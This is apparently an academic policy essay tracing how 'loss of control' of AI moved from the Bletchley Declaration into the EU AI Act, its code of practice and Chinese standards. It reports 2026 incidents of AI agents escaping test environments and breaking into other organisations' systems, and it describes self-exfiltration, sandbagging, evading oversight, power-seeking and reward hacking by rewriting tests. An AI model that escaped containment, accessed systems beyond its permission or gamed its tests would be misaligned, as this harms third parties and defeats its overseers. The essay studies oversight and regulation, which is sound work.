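In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by letting a draft standard skip the formal vote if it had a positive result in consultation. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary". When a draft skips the vote, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version, so the first standards are more likely to contain whatever was easiest to agree on.

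It is also hard to see who is shaping the standards, and so whether safety researchers are influencing the precise content of European AI law. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, that the public has no access to the committee's agendas and minutes or to information about its composition. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

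### In force but not yet applicable

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. A few days before that date, the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July. Articles 14 and 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators postponed the rules mainly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

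The Commission originally proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The adopted law has only the fixed dates. If the standards are late again, providers will have to comply without them unless the duties are postponed again.

The EU formally made vague requirements for human oversight and robustness binding in 2024, but legislators would not let them take effect while their precise content was still missing.

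A law's *entry into force* is when it becomes part of the legal order, and its *application* is when people have to obey it. Article 14 is in force but does not yet apply. The company selling the hiring tool therefore has no legal duty under Article 14 today to provide a stop function, just as a Japanese company has none under Japan's voluntary guidelines.

Controllability will stay voluntary in Japan unless the government acts, whereas human oversight will become compulsory in Europe unless the EU passes another law to prevent that. The prospect of compulsory rules gives companies a reason to prepare. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a note from the law firm White & Case to its clients, advises them to update their plans and warns that the extra time does not materially reduce the work. But the EU has already postponed the rules once, so a company might reasonably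 put off preparing in the hope of a second delay.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes. I think the delay is easier to defend than she suggests, but only if it produces usable standards.

The Omnibus also takes machinery out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028. These will include the stop button for factory robots, which originally came from machinery law.

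A less conspicuous provision may matter more. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling that model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The hiring company could launch its tool in November 2027 and still be selling it to retailers in 2032 with no stop function. Because a significant change would make all the duties apply, the company has a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make the tool safer.

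## Loss of control from the Bletchley Declaration to the EU code of practice

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems but not those for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. Most of the large Western developers have signed a code of practice under which loss of control is one of four systemic risks they must always assess. The idea came into the code from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments made in November 2023, and some of the wording is identical.

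### From Bletchley to recital 110

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the summit's declaration, as did the EU. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned that frontier models could pose substantial risks through "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

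Those fourteen words cover both the use of a capable system to do harm and a system doing something that nobody wanted. The governments did not define alignment or use the phrase "loss of control". In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one reader graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover. Fortune (2023) called the declaration mostly a snapshot of what governments understood about AI at the time.

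EU negotiators were then finishing the AI Act. Recital 110 of the final text lists risks that "international approaches" had identified so far, and the first item is the same fourteen words (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Recital 110*).

Most of the other items come from the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), a voluntary code that the G7 governments published on 30 October, two days before the summit. The table compares the recital with that code.

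| Risk | Earlier text | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and control | Bletchley: the fourteen words | Identical |
| Weapons | Hiroshima: "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | Identical |
| Cyberattacks | Hiroshima: "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery" | "the ways in vulnerability discovery", with the verb moved to the end and "which" missing |
| Self-replication | Hiroshima: models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Identical |
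| Chain reactions | Hiroshima: effects on "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | Identical |

The G7 and EU lists of risks both contain the phrase "design acquisition", which is missing a comma between the two words. Two drafters seldom make the same mistake independently, which suggests copying. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of commitments that American AI companies made in July 2023, has a similar list with the comma in place. That list also includes models that "self-replicate". So the G7 list was probably adapted from the American one and dropped the comma, and the EU copied the G7 version.

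The EU's drafters kept the items in the G7's order but left out the mention of non-state actors and the remark that cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence. The G7 code does not mention alignment, so if the drafters had used only that code, the recital would have covered models that copy themselves but not the broader problem of a system whose aims differ from what people intend.

The EU text repeats a distinctive phrase word for word and loosely cites its source. EU officials also knew the earlier texts, because the EU had taken part in both the summit and the G7 process. Together, these facts are very strong evidence that one government text influenced another.

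### Who wrote the words

The evidence that researchers influenced the declaration is weaker. Neither the declaration nor recital 110 of the AI Act names its drafters. Britain presumably wrote the first draft of the declaration, as hosts usually do, and other governments then negotiated changes. The Act's rules on general-purpose models were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled them in late 2023, so recital 110 was also written collectively.

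The British government's AI taskforce had safety researchers on its advisory board, including Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. A week before the summit, the government published a discussion paper that treated loss of control as one of three broad kinds of risk and cited safety research on it. Safety researchers therefore probably influenced the declaration, but the citation is in a separate document and nobody has shown who proposed the fourteen words.

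Bengio also links the later texts. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a scientific review of advanced AI backed by the governments at Bletchley. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, a full report in January 2025, and a second one in February 2026. Meanwhile, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU code. The title page of its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists Bengio as chair of Working Group 3.

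Working Group 2, under Matthias Samwald, was responsible for identifying risks. Bengio's group, Working Group 3, dealt with technical ways to reduce them. His position gave him an opportunity to influence whether the European rules listed loss of control as a risk, but it does not prove that he did.

Other names on the title page suggest a wider network. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of Bengio's group, was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. Another vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had advised the British government and helped set up its AI Safety Institute. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair of Working Group 4, was lead author of the 2024 paper that criticised governments for relying on technical tools that did not yet exist.

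This is the closest match so far to what Haas called an epistemic community, because the same experts summarised the science for governments and then drafted a regulatory text. The text supports the idea that they brought their knowledge with them, since it uses terms that an engineer from another industry would not have come up with. It uses "sandbagging" for a model deliberately doing badly on a test, "model organisms" for models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, and "self-exfiltration" for a model copying itself out of its developer's systems.

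### What is binding and what is not

The words about control appear in a recital. The duty is in an article, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code.

*Recital 110* creates no duty. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but it cannot override one.

Article 55 is binding on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models against theft. The article does not mention control or alignment. The Act defines a systemic risk, in part, as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could do harm at scale to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Loss of control comes under Article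 55 only because it fits that definition, and recital 110 is the best evidence that the legislators thought it did.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Providers can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, although Samwald and colleagues note that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

Suppose two companies each train a model above the threshold, and only one has signed the code. Both have the same duty under Article 55. If the signatory skips the assessment of loss of control, it breaks its commitment under the code, and the Commission has an obvious reason to doubt that it is complying with the law. The other company has to show by other means that its assessment is adequate, and it could argue that its model poses no risk of this kind. The Commission would cite recital 110 in response, and the EU's courts would make the final decision.

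The division between article and code was partly a political compromise. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators settled on a short binding duty and a code that supplies the details.

### How the code treats loss of control

The code's four mandatory risks are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Samwald and colleagues cite recital 110 and its "international approaches" as part of the basis for the list. They define loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

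The code's definition is broader than the one in the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, which concerned systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Under the code, losing any one of the three abilities over a single model is enough, and even a temporary loss may count. For example, a company that can still shut a model down has lost control of it if the company can no longer direct it.

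To see what a signatory has to do, suppose a company has trained a model that can write software on its own for days at a time.

1. The company describes how loss of control could happen. In one scenario, the model copies its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a rented server.
2. It tests the model in a sealed environment on 20 tasks that together make up such an escape. The model completes 8.
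3. It compares the result with *risk tiers* that it has defined. The next tier starts at 10 tasks.
4. It adds a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model. Earlier models did 30 percent better once testers gave them better tools, so the company counts the result as 8 × 1.3 = 10.4 tasks. The model has reached the tier.
5. It adds the safeguards it had planned for that tier and assesses the model again. It can go on developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

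The last step applies to development as well as sale, so a signatory has promised to stop work on a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The 2016 White House report contained no comparable commitment. However, the company chooses the tasks, the tiers and the margin, and decides what is acceptable, though it has to justify those choices to the AI Office. It must also let independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process.

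The code also lists fourteen capabilities (what a model can do) and ten "propensities" (what it tends to do) that can give rise to systemic risk. Both lists are open-ended. The table includes every item, though the code does not separate them by how closely they relate to control.

| | Closest to loss of control | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Acting autonomously; long-term planning; reasoning about itself, including whether it is being tested; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself or changing the environment it runs in; automating AI research; manipulation and deception | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; serious and lasting infringement of rights; learning new tasks; handling text, images and sound; using tools; controlling physical systems |
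| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; "lawlessness"; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding with other AI systems | Making things up; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems |

For the four mandatory risks, a company must define its tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. That suits weapons better than loss of control. A model that could copy itself but never tries to would get the same score on the 20 tasks as one that tries at every opportunity, if the testers told both to escape. Capabilities are easier to measure, and a company that waits for a bad propensity to appear may act too late, but "alignment" refers to propensities.

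### Two omissions

The term "reward hacking" does not appear in the safety chapter, and the code's other two chapters deal with documentation and copyright. The drafters plainly knew the research, so they may have left the term out because they thought "misalignment with human intent" covered it. The lists are open-ended, so a company could add reward hacking, but nothing requires companies to look for it by name.

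Some of the reporting rules would still help to catch reward hacking. Each company must send the AI Office a specification of how it intends its model to behave, including which principles take priority. This gives inspectors some of the written evidence of the company's intentions that they would need to identify reward hacking. The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A reader of those samples might notice if the model had passed a coding test by rewriting the test.

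The code also omits a shutdown mechanism from its examples of safety measures, even though it defines loss of control partly as losing the ability to shut a model down. The examples include filtering training data, monitoring the model's outputs, releasing it in stages, and stopping it from undermining other safeguards. The code's security measures treat the model itself as a possible "insider threat" and call for isolated environments to keep it from copying itself elsewhere. Article 14 requires a stop function for high-risk systems but does not address whether a system has a reason to resist being stopped. The two regimes therefore cover different parts of controllability, and few products will be subject to both in full.

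### Who signed and who refused

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright provisions. No major Chinese developer had signed.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. His argument is weak as an objection to the code's coverage of loss of control, because recital 110 of the Act clearly describes that problem. It is stronger against the code's rules on outside evaluators, which turn an option mentioned in another recital into the normal procedure.

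Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by Article 55, and it lacks the most straightforward way to show that it complies. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect most companies to have signed out of concern for their reputations, but the legal advantage of signing is enough to explain why they did.

### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said one purpose was to learn how companies stop "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how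 companies monitor the use of their models. More than thirty companies received questions about copyright.

The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents had got into other organisations' computers. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters it was high time for such companies to "get their advanced models under control". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out what the Commission can do if they don't:

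- demand documents and information;
- test a model itself or have others test it;
- order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with a company before ordering it to act. The company can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding without a new law. This is a second way for a voluntary promise to become a legal obligation.

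*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The European Commission has since confirmed the requests. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026) describes them as concerning "recent loss-of-control incidents". The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result.

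So officials now use "loss of control" as a category for enforcement, three years after governments at Bletchley preferred a vaguer phrase. They use it in the code's broad sense of "losing the ability to reliably direct". The incidents fit that sense, but not the International AI Safety Report's picture of systems that nobody can bring back under control, because nothing suggests that the companies permanently lost the ability to stop these agents. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned but traced their internet access to a misconfigured test. The norm's meaning has kept changing since its adoption, which is consistent with Krook and True's account of norms.

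It is unclear whether the Act covers these cases. Luca Bertuzzi called them the first test of the law's limits in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission could point to recital 110, which says that systemic risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model", but a recital cannot override an exemption set out in an article. A better argument might be that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which is where these tests ended up.

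If the lawyers are right, the law behind the code might let the Commission punish only what happens after release, even though signatories promised to manage risks throughout development. A model is arguably most likely to escape before release, while its developers are still finding out what it can do.

The Commission is meanwhile making the code more precise. Its new scientific panel has begun to plan work on evaluations and on each of the four risks that signatories must assess. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Although no company has to sign the code, the paper applies the methods that lawyers use for statutes, examining the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule.

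### Is loss of control too speculative to regulate?

Critics have argued since Bletchley that governments were focusing on the wrong risks. In reactions to the declaration collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert argued that deepfakes and biased outputs were more urgent than the possible but distant risks of artificial general intelligence. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report reflected disagreement among its own experts about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

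Defenders can reply that the code requires companies to check for the risk without assuming it is high, and a company whose model poses little risk can report that. Checking before the evidence is conclusive makes sense when the harm might be irreversible. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened this reply by showing that an agent can break out of its test environment and into another company's systems. But the incidents are much weaker evidence for the extreme scenario, and calling every breach "loss of control" could make that scenario look better supported than it is.

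A researcher who supports work on these dangers made a related complaint in the *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), warning that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined". The code partly answers this by replacing "alignment" with three testable abilities. But it has no agreed measure of when an ability is reliable, so much depends on the tiers that companies write for themselves.

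The other main objection is that loss of control crowds out present harms. The texts partly support this. Recital 110 lists bias, discrimination and threats to privacy alongside issues of control, and the first draft of the code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among its main systemic risks. In the final code, companies must consider loss of control, while discrimination is one of many examples they should consider. The Commission can also already enforce the rules on systemic risk, but the Act's high-risk duties, which cover biased hiring tools, will not apply until at least December 2027.

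But the delay occurred because the standards for high-risk systems were late, whereas the code was ready. It also makes some sense to deal with bias where people use a system, since the same model may be harmless in a spelling checker and unfair in recruitment. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection already apply there, while no older law dealt with a model that resists its developers. So the charge that loss of control displaced bias as a concern holds for the code's list of mandatory risks, but less well for European law as a whole.

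### The summits after Bletchley

While the phrase from Bletchley was becoming part of European regulation, the summits themselves moved away from it.

Government statements about loss of control at first became more specific. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers acknowledged that models might evade human oversight or replicate themselves without permission. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and the EU code later built on that practice.

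The next host, France, dropped "safety" from the title and held an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025. Its declaration was mainly about access, sustainability and the public interest. About sixty countries and organisations signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, while the British government complained that the text did too little on national security and global governance. India then hosted the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026 under the motto "People, Planet and Progress", with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes.

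The norm became binding through the EU's legislative process, which happened to need a list of risks in the same weeks that Bletchley and the G7 supplied one. If the Bletchley summit had taken place six months later, recital 110 might well have included self-replication but not alignment. Under the norm life cycle model, a cascade should have followed Bletchley, with governments repeating the commitment in firmer terms, because it had a norm entrepreneur in the British government, a summit to work from, and the support of both critical states. New Zealand did join the declaration in October 2024, but the later summits broadened their agenda to keep more countries interested, and American policy changed with the election of Donald Trump.

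Britain's taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, with a mandate to test advanced models. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain also changed its vocabulary and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its research on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched an international fund for work on alignment.

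## "Controllable" AI in Chinese principles and standards

Britain swapped "safety" for "security", but Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both. Chinese officials often pair it with *kekong*, "controllable", and *anquan kekong* was a slogan of cybersecurity policy long before it became a principle for AI. In cybersecurity, it meant that China should not rely on technology that a foreign power could use to spy on it or could switch off. Since 2024, Chinese standards documents have also described the danger that AI systems could take control away from people, but China's main binding rules on AI still do not address it.

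### Controllable by whom?

The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) dates the slogan to 2008 or earlier. It became a policy priority after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance. Much of China's internet ran on products from eight American companies, including Cisco, Microsoft and Qualcomm, which Chinese commentators had nicknamed the "Eight Guardian Warriors". Webster recalled in testimony to a US congressional commission that security-minded analysts and officials in China contrasted these products with "secure and controllable" systems.

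In September 2014, rules for banks' computer systems attached some specific requirements to the slogan. Certain products had to be based on Chinese-owned intellectual property, have a "controllable" supply chain and use government-certified encryption. Suppliers also had to deposit their source code with the banking regulator. The United States questioned the rules at the World Trade Organization and China suspended them in 2015, but draft rules for insurers used the slogan again that October.

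In December 2016, Zhao Zeliang of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, called for a "secure and controllable" internet, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. He was announcing security reviews of important products from both Chinese and foreign companies. American businesses thought the phrase was ambiguous and really meant Chinese products, according to the US-China Business Council's *Technology Security and IT in China Benchmarking and Best Practices* (2016). The China Project thought the government wanted to keep outside powers from controlling its networks and to make sure it could regulate and monitor them itself.

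Suppose a Chinese bank can choose between two AI systems for approving loans. A Chinese company built the first on Chinese chips and has given the regulator its source code, but the system has learned to disguise doubtful loans so that staff don't step in. The second, an American system, stops whenever staff tell it to and has no incentive to avoid being stopped, but its supplier could withdraw it if the US government tightened export controls. Safety researchers would call the second system controllable, but the 2014 rules would have required the bank to choose the first.

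*Kekong* does not specify who controls the AI. It could be the operator, the regulator, the Party or humanity in general, so people can agree that AI should be controllable while disagreeing about who should control it.

### From slogan to risk

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which leading universities and research institutes endorsed that May. Under the heading "Control Risks", the *Principles* state that developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems. Another principle encourages research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The OECD's principles, adopted in the same week, had no similar principle, and TechNode (2019) called them bland by comparison.

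In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight national principles. The fifth is headed *anquan kekong*, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders as "Secure/safe and controllable". The text under that heading states that AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and harder to tamper with. It doesn't mention foreign suppliers. The committee had put engineers' requirements under a cybersecurity slogan, which is grafting in Acharya's sense. It also pruned "superintelligence" to "increasingly advanced AI", even though Zeng sat on this committee too.

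An industry alliance linked to the government came closer to the researchers' meaning in a draft pledge of 31 May 2019. Under the same heading, in New America's *Translation* (2019), people should be able to supervise a system and take it over promptly, to avoid "the negative effects of loss of system control". Loss of control here sounds like a malfunction, such as a driverless car failing to brake. The pledge does not suggest that a system might resist being taken over.

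That idea arrived in September 2024 with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the CAC. Its framework deals with control in three senses:

- *Supply.* "Certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools.
- *Malfunction.* Misuse or an outside attack may cause "loss of control", which TC260 lists beside interruptions and declining performance.
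- *Takeover.* A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

The takeover scenario is the last item under ethical risks, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and fertility. The measures against ethical risks are filtering data to prevent discrimination and having emergency controls in important sectors. Neither is specifically about a model that copies itself.

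The September 2025 revision, Framework 2.0, gives this scenario more weight. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-owned China Daily, quotes a new passage on sudden "leaps" in intelligence that might come before the attempt to take control. The revision also made preventing loss of control one of the governing principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix on trustworthy AI. Its first item is a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. The framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations".

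| Text | How it treats control | Loss of human control to AI as a separate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Improve "controllability" | No, but research on superintelligence |
| Industry alliance's draft pledge, May 2019 | People can supervise a system and take it over | No; loss of control is a malfunction |
| National governance principles, June 2019 | "Secure/safe and controllable" | No, but research on "potential future risks" |
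| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Users in important sectors keep AI "subject to human control" | Yes, under ethical risks |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | People keep the final decision; circuit breakers | Yes, and preventing it is a governing principle |

A circuit breaker, like the stop mechanisms in the OECD's clause and the EU's Article 14, does not change a system's incentives. According to Jiang, the new appendix also calls for value alignment. In the 2024 framework, TC260 had asked developers for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", but to limit "value and ethical risks". A model that was well aligned in that sense would never produce a forbidden sentence, but it could still copy itself to another server.

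### Who carried the idea

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the most obvious route from research to policy. Chinese and Western scientists have met in this series since October 2023 without formally representing their governments. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two statements. One, from Ditchley in England, called for coordinated global action. The other, from Beijing in March 2024, set "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves autonomously, seeking power and deceiving regulators.

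Six months later, TC260's scenario included both self-replication and power-seeking. Zeng and Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2019 national principles, had both taken part in the Dialogues, and both fit Acharya's description of insider proponents. Zeng can also reach a much wider audience. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper published a conversation with him about superintelligence (*People's Daily*, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*) and introduced him as head of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

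The standards committee, TC260, put the idea into an official text. Sheehan and Singer report that Framework 2.0 drew on technical organisations close to the government, research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Some of these organisations also meet foreign safety researchers. The participants in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include staff of Alibaba, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a state telecommunications institute, along with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Jaan Tallinn, who had sat on the EU's expert group. Because the list dates from 2026, it shows that the groups are in contact but not how the idea first reached TC260.

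The China AI Safety and Development Association probably mattered less. Universities and state-linked institutes launched it in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, five months after loss of control had entered the first framework. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation was established in Shanghai in 2026.

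### A foreign scenario in domestic wording

The takeover scenario probably came from abroad, or from Chinese scientists who knew the foreign research. Safety researchers have long argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources, copy itself and seek power. That combination does not follow from cybersecurity policy. China had also joined the Bletchley Declaration by then. But the framework cites no research for the scenario, and no drafter has publicly explained where it came from, so the evidence for this origin is limited to similar ideas and shared personnel.

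Other evidence of foreign influence is weaker than it looks. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), on managing AI risks, acknowledges drawing widely on international experience, but it is a separate document, published three months after the framework. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor whom Jiang quotes, credits Framework 2.0 with "further aligning with international norms", though his examples are mostly about labelling AI-generated content. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 Chinese and American documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. Overlap does not show who borrowed from whom, and they collected the documents in April 2024, before either framework existed.

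The wording of the norm has a clearer history, which is Chinese. In September 2021 the committee behind the national principles issued ethical norms, under which people may suspend an AI system at any time and AI must always remain under human control. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which contains the same phrase about human control, in October 2023, and he used the phrase again in July 2026. TC260 states at the start of its 2024 framework that it wrote the document to implement that initiative. The evidence therefore includes both verbatim reuse and explicit citation, the two strongest grades, although "human control" is a common enough idea that someone abroad may have had it first.

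TC260's drafters may have added the idea of self-awareness themselves. Most safety researchers think a system could resist its operators without being conscious. The drafters linked rogue AI to sentience, as the US Chamber of Commerce had in 2016, but unlike the Chamber, they took the fear seriously.

So localisation theory fits this case well, although the older meaning of "controllable" has persisted alongside the new one. In September 2026 the minister for state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An official who promises "controllable" AI today could mean AI that runs on Chinese chips, AI that follows human instructions, or both.

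### What is binding

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the EU's. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent illegal content. If their services could sway public opinion, they must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules apply to services offered to the public and exclude internal research and development, so they would not apply if an unreleased model copied itself out of a laboratory.

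A national standard with more detailed requirements, GB/T 45654, has been in effect since November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) provides it in English. The "T" marks the standard as voluntary, though companies that want their services approved have good reason to follow it. The safety risks it lists include forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of individual rights, but not AI escaping human control.

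The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, was the first national statute of its kind to include an article on AI. Under this article, which resembles Japan's AI Promotion Act, the state supports research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is binding, but it mostly commits the government to these activities and gives developers no specific duty to keep their models under control.

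Guidelines for AI agents, which the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026, come closest to a rule on loss of control. The Straits Times reports that, under the guidelines, developers should get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. This risk is closer to the malfunction described in 2019 than to the takeover described in 2024, but an inspector could check for it. Guidelines of this kind set expectations for developers but carry no penalties of their own.

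Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. A regulator was already responsible for controlling such content, and older internet law supplied the method, so the government could extend a working system. Loss of control over AI had no existing regulator and no older law to build on.

Standards could still become binding quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content have taken effect. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. By comparison, the EU passed its law first and is still waiting for most of its standards.

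### The promises and warnings of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China did not yet have one. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director at the agency, also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. He wanted developers to disclose risks and report incidents and vulnerabilities, but offered them transition periods and "sandboxes" for supervised trials.

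The announcement deserves some caution, because the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024, and neither year produced a law. It is also unclear whether the new one would deal with loss of control. In the long account by National Business Daily (2026), *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, the dangers Wang named were lost jobs, discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data and emotional dependence on chatbots. The description of the plan as a response to American models getting out of control came from a news site, ifeng (2026), in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”*. Life-cycle standards could cover a model before release, which the 2023 rules do not, but the phrase alone does not specify what developers would have to test.

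Thirteen days later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party theory journal that officials read to follow the Party's thinking, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Researchers call this divergence in goals misalignment.

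jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The same post gives reasons for restraint. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing AI down. Even the term for "intelligence explosion" can mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

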